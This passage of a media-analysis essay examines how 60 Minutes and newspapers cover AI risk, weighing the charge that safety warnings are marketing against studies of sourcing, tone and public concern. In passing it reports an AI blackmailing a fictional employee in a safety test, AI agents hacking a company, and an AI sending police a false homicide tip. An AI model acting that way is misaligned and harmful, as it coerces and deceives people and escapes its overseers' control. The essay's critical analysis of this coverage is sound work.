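Reason's main charge against Amodei was that regulation would benefit Anthropic. Testing, paperwork and lawyers cost large and small companies about the same, so a rich company can pay for them while a new competitor may not be able to. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related accusation that same week about Anthropic's disclosure of an AI-powered cyberattack. He said companies were scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released such models, which anyone can download and adapt.

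The companies' political spending complicates this argument. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safety rules. According to Rogelberg, that group opposes others backed by investors in OpenAI. If regulation simply protected the largest AI companies from newcomers, OpenAI's investors should want it too. Anthropic may still expect to gain from particular rules, but Reason would have to say which ones.

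Critics also say the warnings are marketing. They call Anthropic's approach "safety theater", meaning good branding without a firm promise of safeguards. Newport calls the wider habit "doom trolling". He argues that a frightening product seems important, which helps companies recruit engineers and makes investors less curious about revenue. He also noticed that executives softened their forecasts about jobs in spring 2026, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about going public.

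But Newport thought the culture of Silicon Valley was a bigger cause than marketing. He said many people there hold an almost religious belief that machines may one day replace humanity. If so, the executives mean what they say. Newport also disagreed with Reason about the remedy. He wanted an independent body to check AI products before sale, as governments do with cars, which puts him closer to Amodei than to Amodei's libertarian critics.

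Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* blames reporters for leaving that culture out. It describes two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who gather around the web forum LessWrong, try to improve human reasoning, and many of their leading figures regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Effective altruists try to direct charity to where it does the most good, and some argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a great deal of money to prevent it. The article says reporters should ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. It does not mention *60 Minutes*, but its criticism applies to the program's coverage of Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that many of Anthropic's leaders read or post there, but CBS News mentioned neither movement in its article.

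This background would have helped viewers, though it makes the marketing theory harder to believe. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) calls AI doom "a story imposed by the AI industry itself" in its subtitle, but according to Freethink, the story is older than the companies now telling it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded a research institute concerned with dangerous AI in 2000, 21 years before Anthropic existed.

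Cooper put only one of these accusations, the marketing one, to Amodei in the exchanges that CBS, Fortune and Reason published. He told him that some people, whom he didn't name, call it safety theater and good for business. Amodei answered that people could already verify some of what Anthropic said, that the rest depended on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can". Reason called this equivocation. Cooper had asked about money, but Amodei gave what would have been a reasonable answer to a charge of making bad forecasts. A named critic interviewed alongside him could have pointed this out.

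CBS did tell its audience about the conflict of interest. Its blurb for the video *Why Anthropic's CEO spends so much time warning of AI's potential dangers* describes Amodei as warning about AI "while also racing against competitors" to build it. Three months later, he spoke more openly on a podcast, saying that Anthropic's safety work made an "incredible amount of commercial pressure" even harder to bear.

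### Evidence that the warnings are sincere, and that they are right

The executives' warnings could be true even if they have a motive to exaggerate. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the executives may be serving themselves but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Anthropic has also lost business by refusing to release its AI to the government without restrictions. In 2026 the US defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped military contractors from dealing with it. The first real question in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* was why Amodei would not drop the restrictions. His refusal may please other customers, but the lost business suggests it was not just advertising.

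Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, provided better evidence of sincerity when he resigned publicly in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) quoted his claim that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives speak more mildly to the press than they do in private. If he is right, *60 Minutes* viewers heard a toned-down version of what the labs' leaders fear, the opposite of what Newport and Reason suspect.

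One of Anthropic's senior scientists then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". These statements make it hard to argue that the fear is an act, but they are much weaker evidence that the figure is right, since there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a rate.

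Events in 2026 provide firmer evidence. Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* told PBS that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had together hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say Anthropic AI submitted a "false homicide tip"* reported that Anthropic's AI had sent police a false tip about a homicide. Neither case comes close to extinction, but both involved real organisations, so it is no longer enough to dismiss the SummitBridge test because its scenario was made up.

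None of this excuses a report that interviews only employees. Anthropic ran the blackmail test and can look inside Claude, so its employees have evidence that outsiders lack. That is a good reason to interview Batson, and an equally good reason to have an independent researcher examine his findings, because viewers cannot do so themselves. The sincerity of the warnings has no bearing on sourcing. The real incidents do help, because they produce witnesses whom the AI company does not employ. A reporter can ask the Philadelphia police what happened, but cannot interview Kyle, who is a fictional character in the blackmail test.

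### A named sceptic on CBS Sunday Morning

CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), a *CBS Sunday Morning* report from 27 September 2026, took a different approach. David Pogue spoke to the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, and Hinton about the danger of AI that teaches itself to become smarter. He then asked Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI program, whether to take the recent warnings seriously. The framing still leaned towards alarm. Pogue's article, *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, opens by saying that AI going rogue had "left the realm of science fiction" that summer.

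Although Ng was outnumbered three to one, viewers could look up who he was, what he had built and what he stood to gain. They cannot do that when a report introduces criticism with "some people say." A named critic also has to give reasons, which the other side can answer, whereas the anonymous doubters in the Attia profile gave none.

Including an opponent can also mislead viewers by creating false balance, which means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one. Inviting someone to deny that PaLM's training data included Bengali would have been false balance, because Google had published the figure. But well-informed people disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction, and no measurement settles the question. Including Ng was therefore fair, although the three-to-one ratio doesn't show how experts are divided.

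Which critic a report includes matters as much as whether it includes one. A sceptic about extinction could not have told Pelley how long drug trials take, and might have had no view on the treatment of data workers in Kenya. The most useful critic for the Hassabis report would have been a drug researcher. The most useful critics for the Anthropic report would have been a labour economist on the jobs forecast and, on the blackmail test, a safety researcher with no tie to the company, who could have asked how many times Claude did not blackmail Kyle.

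## What research shows about AI news and public concern

Like *60 Minutes*, many other news outlets let technology companies do much of the talking about AI. Researchers have shown this through content analysis, in which they code and count features of many news items, such as topics, tone and sources. Most of them studied newspapers and news websites, where a reporter can add a critic's view in one sentence. A television reporter usually has to get the critic on camera, so the comparison with *60 Minutes* is loose.

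### Who gets quoted, and how the story sounds

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. Industry accounted for 33% of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. That summary describes the 33% as a share of articles, but Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes it as a share of individual sources, which fits the wording of the original study.

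The share was higher at *The New York Times* six years later. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) classified the people in the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024. Of those quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat does not give the number of articles, and the two studies cover different countries and count sources differently, so they do not prove that journalists came to depend more on industry.

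Barakat also noticed that the paper called company employees "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". One article summed up the warnings of civil society groups and academics without naming any of them, much as Pelley did with "Critics argue".

In the five *60 Minutes* reports on AI companies and Hinton, 13 of the 17 appearances, or 76%, were by employees of the company under discussion. That is higher than either newspaper figure. But adding the eleven named people from the reports on data workers, fake nudes and Character.AI lowers the share to 46%. So whether the program relies on industry sources more than newspapers do depends on which reports one counts.

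The best evidence that an article's tone is correlated with whom it quotes comes from *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026). The study analyzed 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded 40 features of each article, including whether it stressed benefits or costs and whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product discussed. A university researcher describing her own system counted as having a stake.

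| Who the article quotes | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but the choice of sources may not have caused them, since a story's subject could explain both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the developer and describe what the product can do, while one covering a discrimination complaint will start with the people affected.

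Reporters could also be critical without quoting a critic. Vicsek and colleagues found that when articles quoted only interested parties but still stressed AI's drawbacks, the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. Of the articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% at *The New York Times* stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% at *The Wall Street Journal*. Pelley did something similar when his team checked the books that Bard had invented.

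The Anthropic report does not fit the pattern. Everyone quoted in CBS's article worked for the company, yet the story was mostly about blackmail, lost jobs and hackers. In 2021 companies usually praised their AI products, but by 2025 some were also warning about them, so a reporter could quote only insiders and still produce an alarming story. Quoting only insiders is still a problem, because nobody checks the companies' claims, whether they are warnings or praise.

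### Hype, and how much of the news is about extinction

Newspapers seem to have been more measured about AI than their critics assume. Of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 46% stressed benefits and 37% stressed costs. Grand promises were rare, and less common than complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. They usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people in industry. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

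That study ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how newspapers covered the boom that *60 Minutes* reported on. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they too found less hype than expected. They criticized the newspapers for presenting AI as unavoidable, which Magalhães said served the interests of the big technology companies. He wanted more space for people who oppose how companies are introducing AI. Even Stahl's Bing report falls short by that standard. The critics it featured wanted safer products and oversight, but none of them said on air that the public could refuse the technology.

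*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* after tools such as ChatGPT had become news. The newspapers wrote most often about effects on society and the economy. They assigned blame for ethical problems, and responsibility for solving them, to society more often than to individuals. Bender wanted Pelley to ask a particular executive to answer for a particular product, and this kind of coverage can raise serious questions without doing that.

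One small study that included television, Obozintsev's University of Delaware thesis, compared three newspapers with one cable news network. The two most common frames were AI as social progress and AI as a Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster, though most stories and segments were positive. The swing between wonder and alarm that critics see in *60 Minutes* therefore also appears in other news coverage.

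The interest 60 Minutes takes in existential risk may be more unusual. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) identified 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported some harm or risk from AI. Of these, 50.6% covered risks to society such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, including loss of control, appeared in 7.2%.

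These percentages are rough because the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to categorize the harms, and its labels matched human coders' labels only moderately well. But labeling errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 7% and 51%. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham and colleagues sorted articles from six countries using a different set of categories and put 20% of the American ones under safety failures and limitations. That category includes both fears of extinction and complaints about chatbots with weak safeguards, so the 20% figure is consistent with the 7%.

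By comparison, at least three of the eight *60 Minutes* reports from 2023 to 2025, those on Hinton, Hassabis and Anthropic, discussed losing control of AI. Eight reports are too few for a firm conclusion, and the program's choice of guests explains much of the difference, since all three had already spoken publicly about the danger. Still, a regular viewer probably heard more about existential risk than a regular newspaper reader did.

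### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics such as Gebru have argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it has this effect on the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

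Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on AI as a catastrophic threat, another on its immediate harms, and the third on its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and openings in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

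The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, a modest change of about 7% of the scale's range. On a 1-to-10 scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

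Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose slightly, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was no longer significant after the correction. If the headlines had distracted people, these ratings should have fallen. One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction, as people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

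Participants in the third experiment, regardless of what they had read, thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of science-fiction scenarios makes the public forget about bias and false information.

The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the experiments show that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her wording is closer to what the experiments can support. Participants read a few headlines and answered questions immediately afterwards, whereas viewers of the Hinton interview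 watched a famous scientist explain his fears at length and may have seen similar interviews for months.

Participants could also give both kinds of risk a high score, whereas funders and legislators have to divide limited resources between them. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on runaway AI has a million less for research on biased hiring software, and a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether talk of extinction changes how such people divide their money and time.

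In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) were not persuaded by that wider version of the charge. Part of the charge is that talk of existential risk attracts investment by making AI seem powerful. Funding for generative AI did increase nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT impressed investors and worried other people at the same time. They also noted that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside tech executives.

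This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the timing as proof, but it does not show that the warnings had no effect on investors or lawmakers. Testing for an effect would require evidence such as grant records and committee agendas from before and after the warnings spread. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the paper is not neutral either.

Broadcast time is limited, and far more of the Hinton interview was about loss of control than about present harms. Viewers may still have cared about biased policing, but they learned almost nothing about it from that report.

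Reporting on present harms may also be the better way to worry people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more than those about extinction. Because they wanted to mobilise the public, they had a practical reason to find out what works. If they are right, Alfonsi's report on Character.AI may have worried viewers more than Hinton's warning did.

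### Whether human-like language changes minds

Stahl called a chatbot "she", and CBS wrote that Claudius had "panicked". Critics worry that such language leads people to overestimate AI. Newspapers use it too. However, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a 2026 analysis of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets, found that such language was not dominant and that its use varied more by outlet than by region.

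Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the worry directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave American participants seven or eight pages of material from published articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Half of each group read a version with human-like language, and the other half read a version without it. For example, the statement that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" appeared in the other version as a statement that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

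Before and after reading the texts, participants answered questions about who is responsible for AI's harms, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work, and whether it is good for society. The researchers kept the 815 people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions testing whether they had understood the texts.

The wording made little difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of 13 measures gave evidence that both versions had affected readers in much the same way, and the other was inconclusive. The evidence was weaker for language models alone. Seven measures favoured no difference, five were inconclusive, and one, on how well AI would do as a teacher, gave weak evidence of an effect.

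To check whether a single reading session was long enough to change people's minds about AI, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the 815 participants articles about catastrophic risks instead. Those readers became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though many warnings of catastrophe focus on it.

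The experiment suggests that critics of *60 Minutes* should worry more about what the program claims than about whether it calls a chatbot "she". But the differences in wording were mild, and reading "behave" instead of "exhibit patterns" is very different from hearing a correspondent ask whether Microsoft killed Sydney. The researchers also warn that small effects could build up with repetition.

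The result also does not justify the program's talk of mystery. Both versions of the language-model text told readers that nobody fully understands these systems, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that claim. Pelley's statement about Bengali was a factual error that different pronouns would not have corrected.

### What *60 Minutes* itself could have changed

Penenberg calls *60 Minutes* the top-rated news program on television for 52 consecutive years. The episode list *60 Minutes season 56* gives between 6.2 and 8.6 million viewers for each of six episodes in April and May 2024, the same season as the Hinton interview. These figures exclude people who watched clips online.

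The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Readers can compare its results over time with the dates of the broadcasts.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | *60 Minutes* reports on AI since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | None of the eight |
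| August 2023 | 52% | Microsoft, Google |
| August 2024 | 51% | Hinton, shown twice |
| June 2025 | 50% | Data workers, fake nudes, Hassabis |

Concern rose 14 points in the period when Stahl and Pelley reported on Microsoft and Google. It then stayed level through the Hinton interview, the most frightening report up to that point. If the interview made viewers more worried, the effect was too small or too brief to show up in a national poll ten months later.

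The size of the program's audience also limits how much of the jump it could have caused directly. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so 14 points represents about 36 million people. An audience of nine million is about 3.5% of adults, so one report could have directly raised the national figure by only about 3.5 points, even if every viewer had gone from unconcerned to concerned. A second report would have reached fewer new people, because many who watched Stahl in March will also have watched Pelley in April. The program could have reached others indirectly, through online clips, coverage in other outlets or lawmakers who saw it, but nobody has measured how many people it reached this way.

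The dates alone can't show whether *60 Minutes* raised public concern, because other events in those months could also have worried people. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before Pew's December survey, and millions of people tried it that winter. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May leading scientists and executives signed the statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Vicsek and colleagues also found that the number of AI articles at the three newspapers rose sharply in 2023. *60 Minutes* may even have been following public concern, since editors choose subjects that people are already talking about.

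No published study of *60 Minutes* appears to have tested the program's influence on viewers with a randomized experiment, or to have systematically coded its AI reports. A researcher could run such an experiment by randomly assigning people to watch the Hinton interview, the Character.AI report or something unrelated, then surveying them that day and again months later. Comparing regular viewers with other Americans would not be enough, because regular viewers are much older on average and may see technology differently regardless of what they watch.
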